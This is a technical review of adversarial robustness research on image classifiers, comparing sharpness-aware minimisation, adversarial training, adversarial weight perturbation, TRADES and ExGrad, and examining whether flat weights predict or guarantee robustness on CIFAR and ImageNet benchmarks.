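To explain why SAM helps at all, Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple classification task. The label y is +1 or −1. The feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of n other features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Together these weak features predict the label well, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift each one's mean from ηy to (η − ε)y. The attacker cannot alter x₁, because it only takes the values +1 and −1, so x₁ is the robust feature.

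The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum. If every weak feature has a weight of 1, the weight on x₁ that gives the highest clean accuracy is

w₁ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2η)

Adversarial training replaces η with η − ε, which multiplies this weight by η/(η − ε). For example, with p = 0.9, η = 0.1, 100 weak features and ε = 0.05, the weight doubles from 11 to 22. Accuracy under attack rises from 87.8% to 90.1%, and clean accuracy falls from 93.0% to 91.1%, because the classifier relies less on useful weak features.

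For SAM, Zhang and colleagues let w₁ vary by up to ε in either direction and look for the value with the highest worst-case accuracy over that range. Accuracy falls slightly faster below the ordinary optimum than above it, so SAM chooses a slightly larger weight. They calculate that SAM multiplies the weight by about 1 + 2ε²/3. With ε = 0.05, this is an increase of 0.17%.

Even that small increase is too large, because an exponent in the proof is given as −w² when it should be −w²/2n. With the correct exponent, SAM multiplies the weight by about 1 + ε²/(3n), an increase of less than 0.001% in the example. This change is in the right direction, but it shrinks further as the number of weak features grows. The model therefore gives little reason to expect SAM to make a network rely on robust features.

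Zhang and colleagues also compare the two values of ε directly and conclude that SAM needs a larger one than adversarial training to reach the same robust-feature weight. But the two values measure different things, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which perturbation is stronger. In adversarial training, ε is a distance in the input and has the same units as η, so ε/η is the share of the weak features' average signal that an attacker can remove. In SAM, ε is a change in a weight. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged but makes the same ε a tenth as large relative to the weights.

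In the experiments, ρ limits the combined change to all of a network's weights, while the proof changes only w₁.

### Blind spots of a single network

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, offer another explanation of SAM's effect. They divide adversarial examples into two kinds. Some change features that people may not notice but that help predict the label across the dataset. Others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots in one set of weights. A network trained from a different random start should learn similar features but have different blind spots.

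To tell these apart, they train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one but from different random starts, and average the probabilities that the four assign to each label. They then compute

JSΔ = JS(original, attacked) / average JS between clean pictures with the two labels

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' output as much as swapping the picture for a genuine one of the new class would. A value near 0 means that it fooled the attacked network and left the others almost unaffected.

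A separate test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to attacked pictures. This returned ordinary PGD examples to their true label only 4.5% of the time, compared with 85.7% for examples designed not to fool the other networks. Blind spots therefore seem to be narrow regions, because a small random change usually moves a picture out of them.

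The table compares two ResNet-50 models trained on CIFAR-10, one with SGD and one with SAM at ρ = 0.3. The attack is 100-step PGD aimed at chosen wrong labels. The last two columns give the share of successful attacks with a JSΔ below 0.10.

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, SAM | Below 0.10, SGD | Below 0.10, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
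| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |

Multiplying these shares by the error rates at 1/255 gives a rough estimate of how often each kind of attack succeeds. Attacks with a low JSΔ fooled the SGD model on about 22% of pictures and the SAM model on about 6%. Other attacks fooled the SGD model on about 12% and the SAM model on about 15%. All of SAM's gain therefore appears to come from removing blind spots. The estimate is rough because the error rates include pictures that the models misclassify without any attack.

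Crawford and colleagues also tested directly whether SAM makes the learned features more robust. They built each attack from the gradients of the four other networks, so that it would target shared features, and measured the smallest change that fooled the network under test. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of this change was 0.38 after SGD, 0.38 after SAM and 1.61 after adversarial training. On SVHN, the figures were 0.65, 0.59 and 1.03. SAM left the features about as easy to alter as SGD did, while adversarial training made them much harder to alter.

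This would explain why SAM helps only at small budgets. Zhang and colleagues' ℓ2 budget of 32/255, about 0.125, is a third of the average change needed to alter the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. At that size, many successful attacks probably rely on blind spots, which SAM reduces. SAM offers almost no protection once an attacker can change the features.

The measure has a weakness, because Crawford and colleagues also used SAM to train the comparison networks for a SAM model. If SAM makes separately trained networks more alike, attacks would transfer between them more often even if blind spots were just as common. The 0.10 cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, because Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds of adversarial example to lie on a continuum. However, the higher accuracy at 1/255 suggests that blind spots did become rarer, and the test of the smallest feature change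 does not depend on a JSΔ threshold. Despite these weaknesses, their explanation fits the experiments better than the claim that SAM teaches robust features.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

Zhang and colleagues also argue for SAM over adversarial training using CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. These corruptions usually change an image much more than an attacker is allowed to, but they aren't chosen to fool the network. On nine types of corruption at severity level 3 of 5, the reported average accuracy was 34.9% for SGD, 32.6% for SAM and 15.7% for ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255. Two variants of SAM scored slightly higher than SGD, at 36.3% and 36.7%.

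Other results make these figures hard to believe. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tested the same type of network on all 15 corruptions and all five severity levels. Ordinary training reached 74.5%, more than twice Zhang and colleagues' figure. Adversarial training reached 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with 8/255. In an undated copy of RobustBench's leaderboard for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the top four models score between 90.9% and 92.8%.

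Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained model had 84.5% accuracy on clean images but only 16.1% on images with altered brightness, close to the 10% expected from guessing. This suggests a fault in the test, perhaps that the images were scaled differently from those used in training, but the published figures aren't enough to identify the cause.

Kireev and colleagues also found that adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 lowers accuracy on corrupted images, but by less than one point, compared with 19 in Zhang and colleagues' results. With a budget of 1/255, it raises accuracy by about eight points. Kireev and colleagues explain that a larger budget lowers clean accuracy, which eventually lowers accuracy on corrupted images too. They argue that earlier studies found no benefit because those studies used published models without adjusting the budget.

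*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ℓ∞ adversarial training could strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, especially those with fog or low contrast. Kireev and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on fog and contrast with every method they tried. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even their best perturbation budgets raised accuracy only slightly, from 47.5% with ordinary training to 47.7% with ℓ∞ adversarial training and 48.4% with ℓ2.

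Adversarial training is not the best defence against corruptions either. On CIFAR-10-C, adding Gaussian noise to half of the training pictures gave 85.0% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Training with noise has an advantage here because noise is also one of the test corruptions. Adversarial training was the only method that improved accuracy on all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital). Kireev and colleagues also tried double backpropagation, a form of input-space flatness regularisation, but it had only a limited effect even after a search for the best penalty strength.

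## Using adversarial inputs and flat weights together

Several methods combine SAM's idea with adversarial training by making the loss on attacked images, instead of unaltered ones, flat in weight space. They are mainly meant to reduce robust overfitting, where an adversarially trained model becomes more robust on its training images while losing robustness on new ones. Most of the flatness discussed here is of this kind, but TRADES and a few other penalties act on input-space flatness.

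### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting in 2020. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele studied it in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 150 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 60, 90 and 120. Shortly after the first cut, loss on attacked test images began to rise while loss on attacked training images kept falling. The final model classified 89.3% of attacked training images correctly but only 37.2% of attacked test images. Early stopping, based on held-out attacked images, raised the test figure to 45.4%.

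Clean accuracy does not reveal this decline. In *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, Li and Spratling (2022) trained a PreActResNet-18 with PGD-10. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.5% at the best epoch to 40.4% at the last, while its clean accuracy stayed between 83% and 84%.

The loss under attack worsens even more than the accuracy. In Stutz and colleagues' experiment, it reached about 4 on test images, whereas a model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. Most of the excess came from images that the model misclassified even without an attack, because it had become very confident in the wrong labels. Accuracy does not depend on confidence, so a method can greatly reduce this loss without classifying many more images correctly.

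According to Li and Spratling, Rice and colleagues tried several established remedies for ordinary overfitting and found that none did better than early stopping. Early stopping is therefore the right baseline for newer methods, because a method that helps only at the end of training may just be preventing a decline that early stopping would have avoided.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang proposed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) in 2020. It looks for bad weights as well as bad inputs:

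min over θ of max over ν of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + ν, x + δ, y) ]

Here ν is a change to the weights. Each training step approximates this objective as follows:

1. PGD attacks every image in the batch, using the current weights θ.
2. With the attacked images held fixed, a search finds a weight change ν that raises the batch's loss further.
3. Training computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked images at the weights θ + ν.
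4. Training removes ν and uses that gradient to update θ.

In each layer, the length of ν is at most a fixed fraction γ of the length of the layer's weights. With γ = 0.01, a layer whose weights have length 20 can change by up to 0.2. Multiplying the layer's weights by ten also multiplies this limit by ten, which avoids the rescaling problem of measures that use a fixed step size.

The one-weight model with loss (wx − 1)² shows how changing the input and then the weight affects the update. Let w = 1.2, x = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. On the original input, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is 0.40. The attack moves x to 1.1, which raises the derivative to 0.70. The weight search then moves w to 1.26, which raises it to 0.85. Training uses this last derivative to update the original weight of 1.2, so it lowers the weight about twice as much as ordinary training would.

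AWP adds little to the training time because the attack already takes most of it. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (*ExGrad*, 2026) timed an epoch on CIFAR-10 at 52.5 seconds with AWP and 44.2 seconds with PGD-10 training alone, an increase of 19%. The table shows their accuracies, averaged over three runs. The attack budget is 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

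| Dataset and network | PGD training, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack | AWP, clean | AWP, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 83.0% | 49.1% | 82.6% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.7% | 51.8% | 86.1% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 53.7% | 24.4% | 54.0% | 25.8% |
| ImageNet-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 75.9% | 44.8% | 73.0% | 43.2% |

On the CIFAR datasets, AWP raised robust accuracy by 1.4 to 2.0 points and barely changed clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100 it lowered both, though this result is uncertain because AWP's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues note that AWP's clean accuracy is sometimes below that of adversarial training, and they suspect that changing the inputs and the weights together makes the task much harder to learn.

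These figures come from each run's best epoch, so AWP's gains on CIFAR go beyond those of early stopping. The gain is much larger at the end of training. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, AWP raised the final robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 37.2% to 45.7%, but with early stopping it raised accuracy only from 45.4% to 46.4%. Most of the difference between the final models is therefore due to reduced robust overfitting. AWP does not always prevent this overfitting, which returned in the same tests when the weight changes were too small.

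### TRADES

TRADES combines ordinary training with an input-space penalty that needs an adversarial search. Its objective for one image is

L(x) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where f gives the model's probabilities for all the labels and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term trains the model to classify the original image correctly. The second penalises the largest change in output that the search finds within the budget.

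Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 after the attack. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence between the two outputs is 0.23, so with β = 6 the TRADES loss is 1.46. Adversarial training would use only the loss on the attacked image, 0.51. If the model instead gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 both before and after the attack, the TRADES penalty is zero and only the clean loss of 1.61 remains. The penalty does not depend on the correct label, so it is low for stable outputs even when they are wrong.

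The value of β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Ye and colleagues tested three values on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.0% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.9% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2% | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.4% | 53.1% | 49.9% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 56.5% | 51.1% |

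With β = 6, TRADES did slightly better than PGD training on clean images and under AutoAttack, but about a point worse under PGD-20. Qin and colleagues had also found that the method that did better under a weaker attack did worse under a stronger one. At similar clean accuracy, AWP was 1.2 points more robust under AutoAttack than TRADES with β = 9. TRADES is another way to train on adversarial inputs, so a developer can add AWP to it too.

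### Flat weights in models that overfit less

Stutz, Hein and Schiele asked whether successful variants of adversarial training have flatter weights. They used two measures, both based on how much the loss under attack rises when the weights change:

- The average-case measure uses ten random weight changes, each up to half the length of the weights in every layer, and averages the rise in loss.
- The worst-case measure searches for the most damaging weight change within 0.075% of each layer's length, and attacks the images at the same time.

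Both measures use new attacks computed for the changed weights, since attacks made for the original weights could understate the loss. The limits on weight changes are relative to each layer, for the same reason as in AWP. Second derivatives, a common alternative measure, are less reliable because they change when the weights are rescaled, even if robustness does not. The largest one was 1,990 for the baseline model, but rescaling moved it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

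The table gives some of their results, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. The flatness values are for the final models, and lower values mean flatter weights. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat weights.

| Training | Final robust accuracy | With early stopping | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
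| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 46.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 47.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Across all the models Stutz and colleagues tested, the average-case measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images, or 0.87 when calculated from ranks. TRADES follows this pattern even though its objective doesn't perturb the weights. The worst-case measure correlated less strongly, at 0.54, which is surprising because AWP trains against worst-case weight changes. They point out that this measure depends more on the size of the region searched, which makes it harder to compare across methods.

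Within a single training run, the weights also became sharper as soon as robust overfitting began, and early stopping gave flatter weights. This is good evidence that sharp weights and robust overfitting occur together.

The evidence that flatter weights lead to a higher peak in robust accuracy is weaker. Without extra data, the final models in the table differ by 8.5 points, but the early-stopped models by only 3.9. Entropy-SGD produced the flattest final weights by the average-case measure, yet its early-stopped model was less robust than ordinary PGD training. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards less confident labels, nearly halved the average-case measure but raised final accuracy by only 1.6 points. Differences of one or two points on 1,000 images may also be due to chance.

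Extra unlabelled images gave a larger gain than any flatness method. They raised early-stopped robust accuracy by 5.7 points, and the model did not overfit. The most robust published models often use extra data too, so we cannot tell from their scores how much flatness alone contributes.

### Predicting the robust generalisation gap

*Fantastic Robustness Measures*, by Kim, Park and colleagues, tested these relationships on 1,344 CIFAR-10 models. The models differed in network, training method, number of attack steps, batch size, data augmentation, and whether they used AWP, extra data or early stopping. The training methods were ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES and MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently.

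For each model, they calculated the robust generalisation gap, which is accuracy under PGD-10 on training images minus that on test images. They then checked which measures could predict this gap from the training images alone. Their main statistic, Kendall's rank correlation, compares every pair of models. It is 1 if the model with the higher value of the measure always has the larger gap, and −1 if it always has the smaller one.

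| Measure | All models | Models with similar loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness in weight space | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| The same, adjusted for weight scale | 0.04 | −0.13 |
| Average-case flatness (Stutz and colleagues) | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.35 |

In the first three rows, higher values mean sharper weights, so on the usual view the correlations should be positive. The first two are close to zero, and the third is negative, meaning that sharper weights went with smaller gaps on that measure. Some other measures had stronger correlations, notably the loss on attacked training images (−0.78), but that last result mostly reflects how closely a model has fitted its training set. Every measure's correlation varied widely with the training settings, and Kim and colleagues conclude that none predicts the gap perfectly.

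These results contradict Stutz, Hein and Schiele's claim that flatter weights go with a smaller gap between training and test loss. Kim and colleagues, however, measured the gap in accuracy rather than loss. They also included larger networks and models with ordinary training, whereas Stutz and colleagues varied the methods and settings for one adversarially trained ResNet-18.

A model can have a small gap between its training and test robust accuracy and still be easy to attack. If an attacker can fool it on every image, its robust accuracy is 0% on both sets and the gap is zero. A model with 90% robust accuracy in training and 50% in testing has a gap of 40 points but is far more useful. Kim and colleagues found that the average-case flatness measure predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap. Flatness may therefore help to compare the robustness of similar models, even if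 it is not a general predictor of overfitting.

Among models with similar loss under attack, the size of the input gradient was the most consistent predictor of the gap. It also held up on more than 100 models from RobustBench, across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. However, larger input gradients went with smaller gaps, which seems to count against gradient penalties.

A likely explanation is that Kim and colleagues measured the gradient on training images. A model that has memorised these images is very confident on them, which shrinks its input gradients. Li and Spratling saw the input gradient shrink on training images late in adversarial training, while a gap opened between these images and unseen ones. A small gradient on training images can therefore be a symptom of overfitting, and the correlation is little evidence about the effect of penalising the gradient directly during training.

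### Flatness under stronger attacks

Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, examined whether flatter models remain more robust when the perturbation budget grows. They compared ways to divide adversarial training among several agents, each with its own share of the training images. In centralised training, all agents contribute gradients to one shared model. In decentralised training, each agent has its own copy of the model and repeatedly averages its weights with its neighbours' weights. The paper covers two decentralised methods: diffusion, which updates each copy before averaging, and consensus, which averages first and then applies gradients computed at the weights from before the averaging.

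The copies differ slightly because they learn from different images. Cao and colleagues prove that, with large batches and a very small perturbation budget, these differences help training leave sharp minima. Consensus leaves them fastest, followed by diffusion and then centralised training. The proof requires the budget to shrink with the square of the learning rate, so it does not cover strong attacks.

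Their experiments used 16 agents and trained separate models for each budget. At 3/255, both decentralised methods reached flatter weights than centralised training, in line with the theory. At 8/255 this pattern did not hold, and diffusion's weights were noticeably sharper than the centralised model's. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with 128 images per agent in each batch.

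| Budget | Training | Final clean | Best epoch, AutoAttack | Final, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | Centralised | 84.60% | 60.97% | 59.55% |
| 3/255 | Diffusion | 90.89% | 70.70% | 68.52% |
| 3/255 | Consensus | 90.73% | 71.90% | 69.18% |
| 8/255 | Centralised | 71.44% | 35.89% | 35.86% |
| 8/255 | Diffusion | 84.38% | 44.46% | 38.71% |
| 8/255 | Consensus | 82.74% | 45.16% | 43.05% |

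At 8/255, the final diffusion model was sharper than the centralised model, but its robust accuracy was almost three points higher. Cao and colleagues conclude that flatness matters but does not determine robustness alone. The centralised model had not overfitted. Its training error was much higher, which they attribute to its effective batch size of 2,048 images, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower than the diffusion model's.

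This makes the centralised model a poor test of flatness, because a model that has barely learned the task can be flat and still perform badly. Comparing the two decentralised methods is more informative. Consensus generally gave slightly flatter weights than diffusion, and its final model was 4.3 points more robust at 8/255, but the difference was only 0.7 points at their best epochs. As with AWP, the flatter method's advantage appeared mostly late in training, when the sharper model overfitted.

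### A gradient penalty that weakens during training

Robust overfitting may also have a cause in input space. Li and Spratling start from a second-order approximation of the loss under attack as the clean loss plus a slope term and a curvature term. Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary training with a built-in gradient penalty.

The strength of this penalty depends on how good the attack is. When the attack moves a pixel in the direction that raises the loss, the weight update tends to shrink that pixel's entry in the input gradient. A poor attack moves some pixels the wrong way, and the update tends to enlarge their entries.

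Li and Spratling measure an attack's effectiveness as the rise in loss it causes, divided by the rise that 50-step PGD causes. If the training attack raises the loss from 0.5 to 2.1 and 50-step PGD raises it from 0.5 to 2.5, the effectiveness is 0.8. During adversarial training, effectiveness fell and the curvature of the loss in input space rose. They propose that each change reinforces the other, because higher curvature makes the gradient a worse guide for the attack, and the weaker attack then regularises less, so curvature rises further.

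To test whether weaker attacks raise curvature, they weakened PGD attacks by shrinking the changes or reversing some of their signs, then trained a robust model on them for one epoch. The less effective the attacks were, the higher the curvature became. To test the other half of this loop, whether higher curvature weakens attacks, they measured attacks on models with different curvature. FGSM and PGD-10 both became less effective as curvature rose, and FGSM declined more. This resembles the failure of one-step training, but the change is gradual and also affects multi-step attacks.

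Li and Spratling also argue that robust overfitting originates in the clean loss. They subtracted part of it from the objective of one-step adversarial training:

L(x + δ) − αL(x)

As α increased from 0 to 1, the gap between the adversarial losses on training and test images shrank. This supports their claim that minimising the clean loss causes robust overfitting, though they acknowledge that they cannot explain why. But a smaller gap can also mean that the model has learned less. At α = 1, the objective rewards only stable outputs, so a model that gives every image the same probabilities would satisfy it perfectly.

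If weakening regularisation is the cause, an explicit input-space penalty should help. Li and Spratling added several such penalties to PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10. Their own penalty, AdvLC, compares the model's scores for each image before and after the attack and penalises the largest 10% of the differences in the batch.

| Training | Clean, best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, final | Seconds per batch |
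|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.4% | 46.50% | 40.42% | 0.326 |
| With squared gradient penalty | 81.4% | 46.45% | 41.90% | 0.425 |
| With CURE, a curvature penalty | 80.7% | 46.24% | 42.38% | 0.445 |
| With GradAlign | 81.5% | 45.01% | 38.96% | 0.445 |
| With AdvLC | 81.2% | 48.73% | 45.11% | 0.337 |
| With AdvLC and averaged weights | 79.7% | 50.55% | 49.73% | 0.337 |

The gradient and curvature penalties recovered only 1.5 to 2 of the six points lost to robust overfitting and did not improve the best epoch. Input-space slope and curvature therefore seem to explain only part of the decline. GradAlign made both figures worse, perhaps because it aligns gradients without limiting their size.

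AdvLC did better and took almost no extra time, since it reuses the attacked images and needs no double backpropagation. When added to one-step training with noise, it reached 47.1% at the best epoch, slightly more than PGD-10 alone, in about a sixth of the time. The way of measuring the difference in scores mattered little, as five alternatives to AdvLC's formula, including the divergence used in TRADES, gave between 46.0% and 47.0%.

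Averaging the weights during training, which tends to flatten the loss in weight space, added another 1.8 points to AdvLC at the best epoch and 4.6 at the end of training. But AdvLC may contribute little to that combination. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training with averaged weights alone was about as robust as the combination on a similar network and had higher clean accuracy. This comparison is approximate because the training recipes differ.

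### Subtracting the clean gradient

ExGrad, published in October 2026, chooses a new mixture of clean, adversarial and weight-perturbed training for every batch. It computes three weight gradients: one for the original images, one for the attacked images, and one for the attacked images at the worst-case weights found by AWP. It then takes a trial step along each gradient, a tenth as long as a normal update, and measures the change in the attacked images' margins (the correct label's score minus the highest wrong score). After undoing the trial steps, it calculates the mixture that should improve the margins most, giving more weight to images with small or negative margins.

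The three coefficients must add up to one but can be negative. A radius R limits how far they can move from an equal mixture. In one experiment at R = 1, the average coefficients at the best epochs were −0.326 for the clean gradient, 0.601 for the adversarial gradient and 0.725 for the AWP gradient. In the one-weight example, where the three gradients were 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85, this mixture gives 0.91, a larger update than any of the three alone.

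The clean coefficient was usually negative. At R = 0.8, it was negative in 58% of batches during the first epoch and soon in almost all of them. The model could still learn from clean images because the other two gradients usually point partly in the same direction as the clean one. The combined update still had a clearly positive component along the clean gradient at R = 0.8, and at R = 1.2 that component was negative only in some batches late in training.

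Li and Spratling subtracted the clean loss in a similar way. ExGrad's average coefficients correspond to an α of about 0.25 in their formula, except that more than half of the adversarial part comes from perturbed weights. When Ye and colleagues fixed the clean coefficient at successively lower values (0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2), accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 55.5% to 57.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 81.2%. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

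AutoAttack gives a less favourable picture of the larger radii. The table compares AWP with ExGrad, using the WideResNet-28-4 on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 82.6% | 56.5% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.8% | 56.5% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.2% | 59.0% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 54.0% | 31.3% | 25.8% |
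| CIFAR-100 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 57.8% | 32.7% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | AWP | 73.0% | 49.1% | 43.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 73.5% | 50.8% | 45.4% |

On CIFAR-10, raising R to 1.0 improved accuracy under PGD by 2.5 points over AWP but slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. The gain is therefore specific to PGD-like attacks, which is plausible because ExGrad chooses its mixture using PGD examples and Ye and colleagues selected each run's best epoch by PGD accuracy on the test set.

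The smaller radius produced a convincing gain on CIFAR-100, where both clean and robust accuracy rose. On CIFAR-10, the gain under AutoAttack was within the variation between runs. On ImageNet-100, ExGrad beat AWP by 2.2 points, but AWP did worse there than PGD training. Compared with PGD training, ExGrad gained only 0.6 points under AutoAttack and lost 2.3 points of clean accuracy. An epoch with ExGrad takes 45% longer than with AWP and 72% longer than with PGD training.

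## Whether flat weights guarantee robustness

The experiments with adversarial weight perturbation suggest that flat weights and robustness often occur together, but they do not show that one causes the other. Walter and colleagues tried to prove a connection in an ICLR 2026 paper. They claim that flatness in weight space guarantees robustness only locally, within some distance of each image where flatness is measured. A September 2026 preprint disputes this local guarantee because the proof leaves out a term that can be larger than all the others.

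### Relative sharpness

Walter and colleagues measure flatness in the last layer of weights only. The rest of the network turns a picture x into a list of numbers called features, φ(x), and the last layer multiplies them by a matrix w, with one row of weights per label, to get the scores. For cross-entropy loss on a single picture, the measure is

κ = ‖w‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ(x)‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to label j. The second and third factors together are the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight in the layer. Walter and colleagues call κ relative sharpness, because a low value means that the loss is flat. It is a simplified form of relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021 so that rescaling between layers would not change the measured value.

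The middle factor depends only on the model's confidence. With two labels at 50% each, the factor is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the model gives one label 99%, the factor falls to 0.0198, so the loss looks about 25 times flatter even if the weights and the length of the feature vector are the same. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a model that gives 99% to the wrong label gets the same low value.

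Larger weights raise the first factor, but they also make the model more confident, which usually shrinks the middle factor by more. If the higher of two scores leads by 5, doubling w multiplies ‖w‖² by four but cuts the middle factor from 0.0133 to 0.00009, so κ becomes about 37 times smaller. Walter and colleagues argue that other measures based on the Hessian have the same weakness, because the second derivatives shrink exponentially as the scores grow. Ordinary training can produce this effect without deliberate rescaling. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) points out that when a linear classifier can separate the data, its growing weights drive the Hessian to zero.

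### From an input change to a weight change

The proof uses the idea behind Zhang and colleagues' argument for SAM, that a weight change can imitate an input change, but applies it to the last layer instead of the first. It has four steps:

1. Assume that moving the input by a distance δ moves the features by at most Cδ, where C is a constant for the whole network, and that the feature vector has a length of at least r. The attack then moves the features by at most a fraction Δ = Cδ/r of their length.
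2. Write the attacked features as φ(x) + ΔAφ(x), where the matrix A rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. The scores are then w(φ(x) + ΔAφ(x)) = (w + ΔwA)φ(x), so the attack has the same effect as adding ΔwA to the weights.
3. Expand the loss around the current weights. With k labels and m features, the rise in loss is at most Δ‖w‖‖∇_wL‖ + ½Δ²κ + kmC³Δ³/24.
4. Assume that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and drop the first term.

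For example, if C is 10 and r is 5, an input change of length 0.1 can move the features by up to a fifth of their length. The rest of the bound depends on κ and the cubic term. Setting the bound equal to the largest acceptable rise in loss and solving for δ gives the distance within which the model should be safe. A lower κ increases this distance, but only up to a limit set by the cubic term.

Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a tight guarantee for real networks. C is usually large for a deep network, and computing it exactly is intractable. Their definition of robustness also differs from robust accuracy, because it limits how much the loss rises, while robust accuracy depends on whether the predicted label changes.

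### Making a network flatter by rescaling it

Walter and colleagues varied flatness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors between 0.25 and 50. They tested four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tracked the loss along the path of a very weak attack, 25 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.025. A ResNet-18 had 90.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attack.

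The loss rose less in the flatter networks, as the bound predicts, and with the largest factors it barely rose on most images. On the others, it stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then rose steeply. This distance was generally longer for images where the unscaled network had low relative sharpness, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

This is a limited test of whether flatness makes a model robust. An attacker still needs the same input change to flip the label, as with the tripled weights of the linear classifier. Rescaling only keeps the loss low until the attack gets close to the decision boundary.

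In another of their experiments, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 raised this to 93%, the same as its clean accuracy. But the adversarial examples found on the original network still fooled the rescaled networks every time, so the rescaling had masked the gradients without making the network more robust.

### Attacks that end in flat regions

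In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) earlier measured relative sharpness at every step of a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, on the same four kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising before levelling off. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks again ended in very flat ones. The "uncanny valley" is this final region, where the loss is flat and the model is confidently wrong.

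The formula for κ explains the pattern. As a two-label model's probability for the correct label falls from 99% to 50% and then to 1%, the middle factor rises from 0.0198 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0.0198. Sharpness therefore peaks near the decision boundary and is low on both sides. The later paper found the same rise and fall in four layers before the last in a WideResNet.

Adversarial training moves the flat region farther from the original input. In their 2024 paper, Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them at 12/255. With small training budgets, the attacks took more steps to pass the sharp region. With budgets above 5/255, the attacks stayed in that region, but they too reached flat regions when the researchers raised the attack budget to 24/255 and the number of steps to 50.

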